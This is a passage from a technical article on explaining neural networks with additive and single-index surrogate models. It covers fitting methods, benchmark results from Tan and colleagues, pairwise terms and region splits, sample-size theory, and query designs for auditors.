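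In the example, each round multiplies the remaining error in the curves by the square of the inputs' correlation, which is one quarter. With a correlation of 0.99, halving the error would take about 35 rounds.

Skipping the rounds is worse. Averaging the centred outputs separately for each input gives ±1.0 and ±0.8, which double-counts the shared part. Di Cecco measured the cost of this shortcut on California house values, using a small network for each curve. Curves fitted separately and then combined linearly had a test error of 0.499, and 40 rounds of backfitting reduced it to 0.380. Backfitting also needs separate parameters for each curve. When Di Cecco made all the curves share one network, each update disturbed the other curves, and the error fell to 0.54 within about 15 rounds and then passed 1,000 by round 40. (Di Cecco fitted these models to the house values themselves and not to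 a network's outputs, but the algorithms are the same.)

### Boosted one-input trees

Boosting also goes through the inputs in turn, but takes very small steps. For each input, the computer uses only that input to fit a small decision tree, which is a step function with a few levels, to the current errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree to the input's curve, moves on to the next input, and repeats the cycle many times. Because the steps are small, the order of the inputs doesn't matter much. The computer usually repeats the whole procedure on several resampled versions of the data and averages the results, which is called bagging. Explainable boosting machines, the best-known models of this kind, use this cyclic method.

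Trees don't require effects to be smooth, so they handle cut-offs well, but they approximate smooth effects with steps. Tan and colleagues found that tree curves can be slightly more jagged than splines, particularly where there are few records.

Stopping after too few cycles also gives correlated inputs too much credit. In the eight-applicant example, with steps of one tenth, the first cycle gives missed payments an effect of ±0.1 and high debts an effect of ±0.075. Debts therefore have three quarters of the effect of missed payments after one cycle, but half in the final fit.

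### Neural additive models

A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up their outputs. Gradient descent trains all the networks together rather than in rounds. The method scales to large samples, but its curves tend to be smooth and have difficulty fitting sharp steps. In Di Cecco's tests on concrete strength, which depends on thresholds such as curing age, a neural additive model had a mean squared error of 80, compared with 48 for backfitted networks and 32 for boosted one-split trees.

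That ranking may not carry over to audits, because those models learned from measured outcomes, while a surrogate learns from a neural network's output. That output normally has no true jumps, so trees should have less of an advantage. Di Cecco also trained a smooth, nearly additive network on the boosted trees' predictions. It did slightly worse than the same network trained on the real house values (0.411 compared with 0.401), which suggests that a smooth surrogate is a poor match for a target made of steps.

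The curves also change from one training run to the next, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, scored this instability on nine datasets, where a lower score means steadier curves. Neural additive models averaged 0.048 without pairwise terms and 0.079 with them. A version in which every term must average to zero over each of its inputs averaged 0.020 and 0.042, respectively. They also simulated data from three known formulas and checked whether the models gave more importance to terms in the formula than to terms outside it. With pairwise terms, the standard model did so 31% to 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the constrained version did so 94% to 100% of the time. An auditor who uses neural curves should therefore impose such a constraint, or at least refit the model several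 times and check which features of the curves recur.

### Choosing the inputs

Tan and colleagues allow the auditor to use either the network's training data, with the outcomes discarded, or new unlabelled data. Training data are convenient if available, but a network may have memorised some of its training records and give more extreme log-odds for them than for similar new people, which would make the surrogate's curves too steep. This overconfidence seems to be common in overfitted networks. When Tan and colleagues trained a network for too long on medical data, a large part of the change in the curves came from the log-odds growing too extreme, although they had expected the curves to become bumpier.

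Fresh records avoid this problem. Fitting the surrogate doesn't require outcomes, so a lender can use last month's applications, including those it refused. Refused applicants are usually missing from the training data because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid, but the network scored them and the audit should cover them.

An auditor can also make up inputs, for example by shuffling each column of the data separately. Shuffling removes the dependence between inputs and so changes the best additive approximation. The network F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the two inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5 in the real population. With unlimited data, the R² values are:

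| Surrogate fitted to | Tested on real records | Tested on shuffled records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled records | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Each surrogate (x₁ + x₂ in the shuffled case) is the best possible for the records used to fit it. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats current applicants should therefore fit the surrogate to their records.

### The benchmark of Tan and colleagues

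In results first posted in 2018, Tan and colleagues compared distilled curves with other additive explanations on five datasets. The target networks had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the distilled surrogates used either boosted trees or splines. The other explanations were partial dependence curves, averaged SHAP values and averaged gradients, which multiply the slope of F with respect to an input by that input's value. The table gives the root mean squared difference between each explanation and the network's output on test data. The last three rows are in log-odds.

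| Data | Records | Inputs | Trees | Splines | Partial dependence | SHAP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,000 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Loan scores | 42,506 | 22 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Telescope signals | 19,000 | 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | 46 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| FICO credit risk | 9,861 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

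The distilled surrogates were the most faithful on every dataset, as expected, because only their curves were fitted to match the network. Trees and splines were almost equally faithful, so the choice between them mattered far less than whether the curves were fitted to the network at all. Even the best additive surrogate can be a poor match for the network. On the telescope data its error was 1.75 in log-odds, which is enough to change a probability of 50% to 85%.

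Tan and colleagues also measured how well each explanation predicts the real outcomes, using the root mean squared error for rentals and loans and the C statistic for the classifiers:

| Data | Network | Trees | Splines | Partial dependence | SHAP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Loan scores (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 6.04 |
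| Telescope signals (C) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.890 | 0.810 |
| Pneumonia deaths (C) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.821 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| FICO credit risk (C) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.793 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, nearly every additive explanation predicts as well as the network, so the network's interactions add little accuracy. They do add a lot of accuracy on the bicycle rental data.

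A few extreme slopes can make the gradient curves very inaccurate. For a smaller network on the telescope data, the curves had an error of 35 log-odds because 16 slopes exceeded 1,000 in magnitude, while 99% lay between about −6 and 6.

SHAP may have done poorly partly because Tan and colleagues averaged its values at each unique value of an input, which leaves a lot of noise when most input values occur only once. Selbæk and Hammer averaged over bins instead, and their SHAP curves usually beat partial dependence on real data. As a control, they binned the network's own predictions the same way. The resulting curves did worse than those of every explanation method, so binning alone can't account for the good scores.

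Tan and colleagues also planted known effects to test whether the surrogate's curves had the right shape, since high fidelity doesn't prove that they do. They added 1.0 to the recorded bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network. The surrogate's humidity curve rose by about that amount in that range. In another test, they trained a network on pneumonia data with blood oxygen and breathing rate grouped into bands. When they fitted the surrogate to the ungrouped values, its curves recovered the bands.

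A third test, reported in a later version of the same work, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), went less well. Tan and colleagues doubled the rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network on the altered data. The data also include the "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the real one, and a bump appeared in the surrogate's curves for both. Tan and colleagues conclude that additive explanations spread effects over correlated inputs. But the retrained network may itself have used both temperatures, in which case the surrogate was correct.

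### Whether people can use the curves

The later version includes a user study with 50 people, all STEM doctoral students or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one explanation of the bicycle network and answered questions about it. In the main comparison, 24 people saw either five additive curves or a decision tree of depth four that used the same five inputs.

| | Additive curves | Decision tree |
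|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five inputs correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Described the morning and late-afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The groups were small, and they differed by about three people in how many found the error. The difference for the daily peaks is too large to be due to chance.

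People were bad at reading exact numbers off the curves. When Tan and colleagues cut the explanations down to two inputs, only 14% of the people shown curves could work out how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees, compared with 83% of those shown a linear formula and everyone shown a two-level tree. An auditor can easily fix this by printing a table of values next to each plot.

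The peaks are a more serious problem, because the additive curve for the hour averages two different patterns. On working days, rentals are highest from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening. At weekends, they are low at those hours and highest around midday. People who read the curve correctly therefore learned something false about weekends.

### Adding pairwise terms

One remedy is to add a surface for each of the strongest pairs of inputs. The auditor fits the curves first, then tries each pair on the remaining errors F − g and ranks the pairs by how much each reduces those errors. Ten inputs give 45 pairs, and the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data give 1,035. An auditor who can query the network can shorten the list by measuring interactions directly, for example with SAILS, the method of Heiß and colleagues. After adding the top pairs, the auditor refits everything and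 purifies the result, so that the surfaces contain only what the curves can't express.

Adding terms for pairs of features to the bicycle surrogate reduced its error on actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network itself. Tan and colleagues don't report how closely this larger surrogate matches the network, but we can estimate it. If the network's errors are unrelated to the surrogate's mismatch with the network, the squares of the two should add up to the square of the surrogate's error on rentals. This nearly holds for the purely additive surrogate, whose mismatch was 0.92: 0.92² + 0.38² is 0.995², close to the measured 0.98². Adding pairs therefore reduced the mismatch to an estimated √(0.60² − 0.38²) = 0.46.

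On loans, the pairwise terms reduced the error on the real scores from 2.35 to 2.13. On pneumonia and credit risk, they made no difference. The published telescope result also shows no gain, but it may be a copying mistake because it is identical to the additive surrogate's result, including the margin of error. Interactions do matter on the telescope data, since a plain decision tree did better than the additive surrogate (0.914 compared with 0.908).

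With pairwise terms, nobody can read the full effect of an input off a single plot. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour has one curve and appears in seven surfaces. Moving from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals for most records, depending on the other inputs. Across 24 datasets, boosted models with pairwise terms used about 15 surfaces on average. The surrogates that a language model wrote for Liu and Yang had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 pairwise products. Over all the kinds of model in that study, their log-odds were off by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's 42 terms, so they had about a third less error with about three times as many terms.

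### Splitting the input space

The other remedy is to divide the inputs into regions and fit an additive model in each. For F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, a single additive surrogate has an R² of 0.67. Fitting separate surrogates for positive and negative x₂ raises this to 0.88, and using four well-chosen ranges of x₂ raises it to 0.96. Adding a pairwise term to the single surrogate would instead raise R² to 1.

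Herbinger and colleagues used trees to split the inputs into regions, each with its own linear surrogate. They tested this on models of x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The product accounts for 15% of the variance, so a single linear surrogate has an R² of 0.85. Cutting the range of x₃ into k equal parts divides the missed variance by k², so R² should be 0.963 with two regions and 0.999 with sixteen. The trees matched these values exactly when the audited model was a correctly specified linear model. For a boosted-tree model, about 14 regions gave an R² of 0.991 on new records. Most of the gain comes from the first split, and further splits quickly make the surrogate unreadable, since sixteen regions with ten inputs produce 160 curves.

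Regions work best when the network switches between rules. In another simulation, the effect of one input depended on a yes-or-no input and on whether a third input was above its mean, so four regions were enough. SLIM, an algorithm that tries every split and keeps the one that most reduces the error, found four regions every time. Two others, MOB and CTree, use a significance test to choose the input to split on. They tended to split on the input whose effect was changing instead of the inputs that changed it, and produced many more regions with lower fidelity. But for smooth interactions, MOB and CTree gave more stable regions. All of these trees used linear models in each region, so a curved effect causes splits unrelated to interactions. Fitting splines in the regions avoids this.

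A single set of regions duplicates every curve, including those of inputs that don't interact. Conditionally additive local models (CALMs), proposed in the 2026 paper with the bicycle example, give each input its own regions. The method first trains an accurate black-box model. For each input, it then searches for splits on the other inputs that make that input's effect more uniform within each part, and keeps the splits that most improve the match with the black box. Finally, it fits one curve per region. In the bicycle model, the hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour's effect is to add 246 rentals on a working day and subtract 122 on a day off. The published version fits the curves to real outcomes, but an auditor could fit them to the network's outputs instead.

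On the 24 datasets, CALMs added about 8 curves to a plain additive model and always predicted outcomes at least as well as it did. They predicted better than boosted models with pairwise terms on 1 dataset, equally well on 12 and worse on 11. In one study, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly from the CALM plots and 34% from a curve and heatmaps, but practice may have contributed to the difference because the researchers didn't vary the order of the two formats.

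The auditor also has to decide how many levels of splits to allow. On the regression datasets where interactions mattered, one split per input closed 17% of the accuracy gap between the additive model and the black box, two levels of splits closed 37%, and three levels closed 49%. Each further level roughly doubled the typical number of interactions to read, from about 2 to 4.5 to nearly 10. The second level closed another 20 points of the gap, but the third closed only 12.

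## How many samples an additive surrogate needs

The number of samples an additive surrogate needs depends on how fast its estimation error shrinks. Stone proved that for spline fits, this error shrinks at the same rate with many inputs as with one, whether or not the target is additive. The theorem allows any outcome with finite variance, so the outcome can be a network's output.

### Where the rates come from

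The simplest case is a Lipschitz function (one whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit) of a single input, with n noisy labels. We can estimate it by cutting the input's range into K equal pieces and averaging the labels in each. Treating the function as flat within a piece adds a squared error of about 1/K². Each average uses about n/K samples, so the noise adds about K/n. The two errors balance when K is about n^(1/3), which makes the total about n^(−2/3). For a sum of p such curves, the total error is about p·n^(−2/3).

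Without additivity, the auditor has to divide the input space into K^p cells, and each cell gets only n/K^p samples. The balance is now at K = n^(1/(p+2)), with an error of about n^(−2/(p+2)). With 10 inputs and a million samples, an additive fit can use 100 pieces per input, compared with about three for a general fit. The table ignores constants, so only the comparison is meaningful.

| Samples | Additive, 10 inputs: 10·n^(−2/3) | General, 10 inputs: n^(−1/6) |
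|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |

A general fit would need 10¹⁸ samples to bring its error down to 0.001.

Smoother functions are easier to estimate. For a function of one input with α derivatives, the squared error shrinks at the rate n^(−2α/(2α+1)) as the sample size n grows, or n^(−4/5) if the function is twice differentiable. For p inputs without additivity, the rate is n^(−2α/(2α+p)). Haris, Shojaie and Simon (2018) prove in *Nonparametric Regression with Adaptive Truncation via a Convex Hierarchical Penalty* that a penalised fit with interactions reaches this rate when p is less than 2α.

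Stone's result also covers the derivatives of the curves, which matter to an auditor who checks whether a curve slopes the right way. The one-input rate for the slope of a twice-differentiable curve is n^(−2/5). With 10,000 samples, this gives 0.025 for the slope, compared with 0.0006 for the curve itself. A surrogate can therefore match the network's outputs with far fewer samples than it needs for reliable slopes.

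### Many inputs, few of which matter

Some networks take thousands of inputs but depend on only a few. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, studied the case where s of d inputs matter and nobody knows which. With penalties on the size and roughness of each curve, the squared error is at most a constant times

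s·log d/n + s·n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

The first term comes from selecting the right inputs. There are at least (d/s)^s ways to choose s inputs from d, and the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows with the logarithm of that count. The second term comes from estimating s curves, and it would remain even if the auditor knew the right inputs in advance. Raskutti and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, as long as s is small compared with d.

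With 10,000 samples, twice-differentiable curves and 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, the selection term is 0.0035 and the smoothness term is 0.0032. With 100,000 candidate inputs instead, the selection term rises to 0.0058, so the total grows by only about a third. Irrelevant inputs therefore add little error, at least under the theorem's assumptions of an additive target, independent inputs and normal noise.

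More often, perhaps, every input matters a little. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, measure this with a number q between 0 and 1. They limit the sum of the curves' sizes, each raised to the power q, so a small q means that a few curves dominate. The best possible rate is then

(log d/n)^(1−q/2) + n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

If α is at least 1/q − 1/2, the first term always dominates. This term is also the best rate for a linear model with similarly spread-out coefficients, so fitting curves takes no more samples than fitting straight lines, apart from constants. For q = 1/2, the threshold is α = 1.5, which twice-differentiable curves meet. Lipschitz curves have α = 1, so which term dominates depends on the number of inputs, d. With 10,000 samples, the first term dominates for these curves once d exceeds about 16.

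### When the target is not additive

All these rates except Stone's assume an additive target. Haris and colleagues drop this assumption and prove an oracle inequality, which compares the fit with any additive approximation f* that uses s inputs. One version requires that the inputs are not too strongly dependent. Up to constants in the second term, it says that

error of the fit ≤ 4 × error of f* + max(s·n^(−2α/(2α+1)), s·log p/n).

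The factor of 4 greatly weakens the guarantee for a surrogate. If the network has an additive share of 0.84, the error of f* is at least 16% of Var(F), so the inequality guarantees an R² of only 0.36 even with unlimited data. A second version of the inequality replaces the 4 with 1 and needs no condition on the dependence between inputs, but its other term shrinks much more slowly as the sample grows. For twice-differentiable curves, halving that term takes 5.7 times as many samples, compared with 2.4 times in the first version.

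Both versions measure the error only at the inputs used for fitting. This is informative when the labels are noisy, because the fit has to separate the signal from the noise. But a network's outputs contain no noise, and a least-squares fit directly minimises the error at those inputs, so we already know it will do about as well there as f*. The inequality doesn't bound the error at new inputs, which are the ones that matter in an audit.

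Theory for boosted trees is recent. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves an error of order p·n^(−2/3) for Lipschitz curves, which is the best possible rate. The proof covers modified explainable boosting machines that average their trees instead of adding them up, and there is no equivalent proof for the standard version. The paper also gives confidence intervals for each curve. In simulations with 1,000 samples and 5 to 20 inputs, the modified machines' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from refitting a standard machine to resampled data did so 29% to 51% of the time. But the standard machines were more accurate. With 20 inputs, their typical error was 0.58, compared with 1.00 for the modified machines.

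An auditor can't apply these guarantees directly to a surrogate, because Fang and colleagues assume that the label is an additive function plus noise that is independent of the inputs. In a surrogate fit, the label is F(x), and whatever the curves miss depends entirely on the inputs.

### The interaction remainder as noise

The interaction remainder acts like noise in a surrogate fit, because the fitted curves adjust to the remainders in the particular sample. A short calculation gives the size of the resulting error for a least-squares fit.

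Let b(x) be the list of T basis terms in the surrogate, such as 1, x₁ and x₂, and let θ be the coefficients that would fit best with unlimited data. Then

F(x) = θ′b(x) + r(x),

where r is everything the surrogate misses. It consists of the interaction remainder and any part of the best curves that the basis terms can't represent. Because θ gives the best fit, the average of r times any basis term is zero. With n samples, the fitted coefficients are

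θ̂ = θ + Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)b(xᵢ),

where Σ̂ is the average of b(xᵢ)b(xᵢ)′ over the sample. Its counterpart for the whole population is the second-moment matrix Σ = E[bb′]. The estimation error on new inputs is (θ̂ − θ)′Σ(θ̂ − θ). For large n, Σ̂ is close to Σ, and this becomes

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ r(xᵢ)r(xⱼ) b(xᵢ)′Σ⁻¹b(xⱼ).

When i and j are different samples, the term averages to zero, because r·b does. That leaves n terms with the same average, so

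estimation error ≈ E[r² b′Σ⁻¹b]/n.

Statisticians call b′Σ⁻¹b the leverage of an input. It is large for unusual inputs, which influence the fit most, and its average is T, the number of basis terms. If the size of r is unrelated to leverage, the formula simplifies to T·E[r²]/n, the usual result for noise of constant variance. But interactions are often strongest at unusual inputs, which makes the error larger than T·E[r²]/n.

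The running example, F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, shows the difference. With the basis 1, x₁, x₂, the matrix Σ is the identity, the remainder is x₁x₂ and the leverage is 1 + x₁² + x₂². So

E[r² b′Σ⁻¹b] = E[x₁²x₂²(1 + x₁² + x₂²)] = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

The estimation error is 7/n, whereas constant-variance noise would give 3/n. Since Var(F) is 3, keeping the error below 1% of Var(F) takes about 233 samples instead of 100.

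More flexible curves widen the gap. In the next table, each curve is a polynomial, even though the best curves are straight lines.

| Highest power of each input | Basis terms | n × error, constant-variance formula | n × error, correct formula | Samples for an error of 1% of Var(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 233 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 567 |
| 10 | 21 | 21 | 241 | 8,033 |

High powers and x₁x₂ are both very large at extreme inputs. Step functions avoid this problem. If the inputs are independent and each step covers an equal share of the population, every input has the same leverage, so the simple formula T·E[r²]/n is correct.

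### Choosing a sample size

Suppose that a network has 20 independent inputs and the auditor gives each curve 11 equally filled steps. Each curve then has 10 free terms, because its average is fixed at zero, and with the constant there are 201 terms in total. If the steps follow the curves closely, r is almost entirely the interaction remainder. The samples needed to keep the estimation error below 1% of Var(F) are then:

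| Additive share of the network | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 6,700 |
| 0.84 | 3,200 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 |

If the remainder were concentrated on high-leverage inputs as much as in the running example with straight lines, these numbers would be 7/3 times as large, or about 7,500 for a share of 0.84. For a share of 0.99, the formula gives 201 samples, which is too few to trust because a fit with 201 coefficients can match 201 outputs exactly, and the approximation Σ̂ ≈ Σ requires n to be much larger than T.

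For typical networks on tabular data, a few thousand samples are enough to fit the curves, and measuring fidelity requires additional fresh queries. More fitting samples would barely raise R², because the remaining error is approximation error.

The number of terms matters as much as the additive share, so it helps to give each curve only as many as it needs. Haris and colleagues do this automatically with a penalty that is heavier on higher-order terms. They used it to tell two bowel diseases apart from the activity of 1,000 genes in 85 patients. On average, the model kept 13 genes, with 5 straight lines, 7 quadratics and 1 cubic. That makes 22 terms, compared with 78 if every curve had used the maximum of six. (They fitted the model to diagnoses and not to a network, but the saving works the same way.)

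The formula also explains Stone's rate for networks with interactions. With K terms per curve, the error from representing the curves falls like K^(−2α), and the estimation error rises like K·E[r²]/n. Balancing the two gives n^(−2α/(2α+1)), where the remainder acts like the noise in ordinary regression. If F is exactly additive, r contains only the error in representing the curves, which shrinks as K grows, so the auditor can use almost as many terms as the sample allows. For Lipschitz curves, the squared error then falls roughly like n^(−2), compared with n^(−2/3) when there are interactions.

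An auditor can estimate the error without knowing the additive share in advance, by multiplying each squared residual by its leverage, averaging the products over the sample, and dividing by n. The same idea gives robust standard errors, which allow the size of r to vary. In the running example, the usual standard error for the slope of x₁ is too small by a factor of √3, so a nominal 95% interval contains the correct slope only about 74% of the time.

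Fitting the surrogate at two sample sizes also helps show whether more samples would improve it. For a fixed set of terms, the mean squared error on new inputs is roughly a constant approximation error plus an estimation error proportional to 1/n. Halving the sample therefore doubles only the estimation error. If R² is 0.82 with 5,000 samples and 0.83 with 10,000, it should level off near 0.84.

The audit of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, fits this pattern. The surrogate's mean squared error was about 12% higher with 1,000 people than with the largest sample. By the formula T/n, the surrogate behaved as if it had roughly 125 free terms, though the published errors are rounded, so the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 180.

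### Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can choose the inputs can do much better if the network is exactly additive. Pick one record a as an anchor and query F there. Then change one input at a time, keeping the others at their anchor values, and record the outputs. For an additive F,

F(x) = F(a) + Σⱼ [F(a with input j set to xⱼ) − F(a)].

With K grid points per input, one of which is the anchor value, this takes p(K − 1) + 1 queries. Ten inputs with 25 grid points each take 241 queries, while querying every combination would take about 10¹⁴. No method can use fewer than 241, because an additive function on this grid has 241 unknown numbers. The curves are exact at the grid points without any fitting, so the auditor only has to interpolate between them.

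The result can be terrible if F has interactions. In the running example with the anchor (1, 1), the two curves are F(x₁, 1) = 2x₁ + 1 and F(1, x₂) = 2x₂ + 1, and F(1, 1) is 3. The surrogate is therefore

g(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1,

and it misses F by (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). The mean squared error is 2 × 2 = 4 and Var(F) is 3, so R² is −1/3. The anchor (0, 0) gives x₁ + x₂, the best additive approximation, with an R² of 2/3. Both designs use the same number of queries, and nothing in the queries themselves shows which anchor is better.

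The anchor (1, 1) is no worse than average. For a general anchor a, the surrogate differs from F by (x₁ − a₁)(x₂ − a₂), which is the four-point difference between x and a. If the auditor draws the anchor at random from the population, the mean squared error is again 4 on average. For any network with independent inputs and only pairwise interactions, a random anchor gives, on average, four times the error of the best additive approximation. If the network's additive share is 0.84, the surrogate's average R² would be 0.36. Higher-order interactions increase the factor, to 8 for three-way terms.

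Averaging the surrogates from several random anchors shrinks the excess, and the average approaches the partial dependence curves as the number of anchors grows. With B anchors and pairwise interactions, the factor of 4 becomes 1 + 3/B. In the example with 10 inputs and 25 grid points, a network with an additive share of 0.84 would need 48 anchors, or 11,568 queries, to reduce the excess to 1% of Var(F). Least squares on random inputs needs about 3,856 queries for the same precision with 25 steps per curve. Changing one input at a time therefore needs the fewest queries when the network is additive, but for this network it needs about three times as many as random sampling.

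The design is still useful for a quick test of additivity. After building the surrogate from 241 queries, the auditor can query F at new combinations of the grid values. A single mismatch larger than rounding error proves that F isn't additive. If the anchor is an applicant's record, the design also shows exactly how the network would respond to changes in that record.

### Finding a few relevant inputs by querying

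With thousands of inputs, even one-at-a-time queries become expensive. Tyagi and Vybiral (2019), in *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, change many inputs at once. They scale each input to lie between −1 and 1 and use 0 as the anchor. To measure every curve at the value c, they toss a coin for each input. The first query sets the "heads" inputs to c and the others to 0, and the second query does the opposite. For an additive F, the difference between the two outputs is

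Σⱼ ±φⱼ(c),

where φⱼ is the curve for input j, measured from its value at 0, and the coin decides its sign.

Each new set of coin tosses gives another equation in the same d unknowns. If only s of the unknowns are nonzero, compressed sensing can recover them all from about s·log(d/s) equations by finding the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The auditor repeats this on a grid of values of c fine enough that each relevant curve is away from zero at some grid point.

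The theorem doesn't give the constant in front of s·log(d/s). The next table uses 5.6, which worked in simulations of a related method, and assumes 5 relevant inputs and 7 grid values.

| Inputs | One at a time | Coin-toss design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,001 | about 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 600,001 | about 3,900 |

The method tolerates errors in the outputs if the largest error at any query is small enough compared with the smallest curve the auditor wants to detect. The errors can take any form, including weak interactions or rounding by the system that reports the scores. A network with a high additive share can still exceed this limit if its interactions are strong at a few unusual inputs, and records with half of their inputs set to 0 are likely to be unusual.

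Tyagi and Vybiral extend the design to pairwise interactions. They split the inputs into two groups and take a four-point difference that swaps a whole group instead of one input, so only interactions between the groups remain. One split would miss pairs that fall in the same group, so they use a family of splits, about log d in number, that separates every pair at least once. For S₁ inputs that act alone and S₂ interacting pairs, the number of queries grows like

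S₂·log(d²/S₂)·log d + S₁·log(d/S₁).

This hides large constants. With 1,000 inputs, 5 interacting pairs, 11 grid values per input and 12 splits, the pairwise part alone takes about 350,000 queries times an unspecified constant. That is far fewer than the 50 million parameters of a model with a table for every pair, but a lot for an audit. For three-way and higher interactions, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of interactions, and the proof requires that no input appears in interactions of different orders.

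*Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues, 2016) describes the related method, which finds interactions by estimating how the slope in one input changes with another. If k inputs matter and none belongs to more than ρ interacting pairs, the number of queries grows like k·ρ·(log d)³. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 inputs, the method recovered all the relevant inputs and pairs, and adding random noise to the outputs raised the number of queries about a hundredfold. An ordinary trained network has no such noise, so the smaller count applies. But the theory requires three continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have. The method of Tyagi and Vybiral requires only a form of continuity that ReLU networks satisfy.

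A typical credit or medical table has perhaps 20 inputs and 190 pairs, few enough to test one by one. The sparse designs become worthwhile with thousands of inputs, mainly for screening. Their curves are anchored at 0, so they can be as misleading as those anchored at (1, 1). Once the auditor knows which inputs and pairs matter, a least-squares fit to real records gives better curves, and the number of samples it needs depends only on the remaining terms.

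## Fitting a single-index surrogate

A single-index surrogate has only one curve, but it is harder to fit than an additive model because the auditor has to find the curve and the weights together. For fixed weights, finding the curve is easy. Write u = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ for the index. For any link m,

E[(F − m(u))²] = E[(F − E[F | u])²] + E[(E[F | u] − m(u))²].

Only the second term depends on m, and it is zero when m(u) = E[F | u]. The best link therefore gives each index value the average of F over all inputs with that value. With this link, the surrogate's R² is

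R²(β) = Var(E[F | u]) / Var(F),

the share of the network's variance that the index explains. The best single-index approximation uses the direction β that maximises this share. Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, note that the squared error is generally not a convex function of the direction. A search can therefore stop at a direction that beats its neighbours but is far from the best, and several directions can tie.

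### The running example

Take F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, scale the weights so that β₁² + β₂² = 1, and write t = β₁β₂. Among inputs with index u, x₁ + x₂ averages (β₁ + β₂)u and x₁x₂ averages t(u² − 1). The best link is the sum of these two averages, and its variance is

1 + 2t + 2t².

The explained variance increases with t, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the weights are equal. The best direction is therefore (1, 1), which explains 2.5 of Var(F) = 3, so R² is 5/6. In terms of s = x₁ + x₂, the surrogate is s + s²/4 − 1/2. Its R² is higher than the 2/3 of the best additive approximation because s² contains the product x₁x₂. However, it gives the same output for all inputs with the same sum, so it returns 2.5 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0), where the network returns 3 and 2.

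A single-index surrogate fits F = (x₁ + x₂)² exactly, while the best additive surrogate has an R² of 1/2. The ranking is reversed for F = x₁² − x₂². An additive surrogate is exact, but the best link for a single index is (β₁² − β₂²)(u² − 1), which explains at most half of the variance. It explains half when the index uses only x₁ or only x₂, and none when the two weights are equal. Neither family contains the other, so we can infer little from a low score for one about how well the other would do.

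### Finding the direction by linear regression

If F really is a single-index function, ordinary linear regression can often find its weights even though the link is not a straight line. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace this method to work by David Brillinger in 1982. It relies on Stein's lemma, which states that for standard normal inputs

E[xF(x)] = E[∇F(x)],

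where ∇F is the gradient, the list of F's slopes in each input. The left side gives the regression coefficients. If F = m(u), the gradient at every input is m′(u)β, so the right side is E[m′(u)]β. The regression line may predict F badly, but its coefficients have the right proportions.

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) shows that, under suitable conditions, any regression of the maximum-likelihood type recovers the index weights up to scale, even with the wrong link. The inputs need not be normal, but they must meet a weaker condition. Among data points with the same index value, the average of each input variable must be a linear function of the index. All elliptically symmetric distributions, including the normal, meet this condition.

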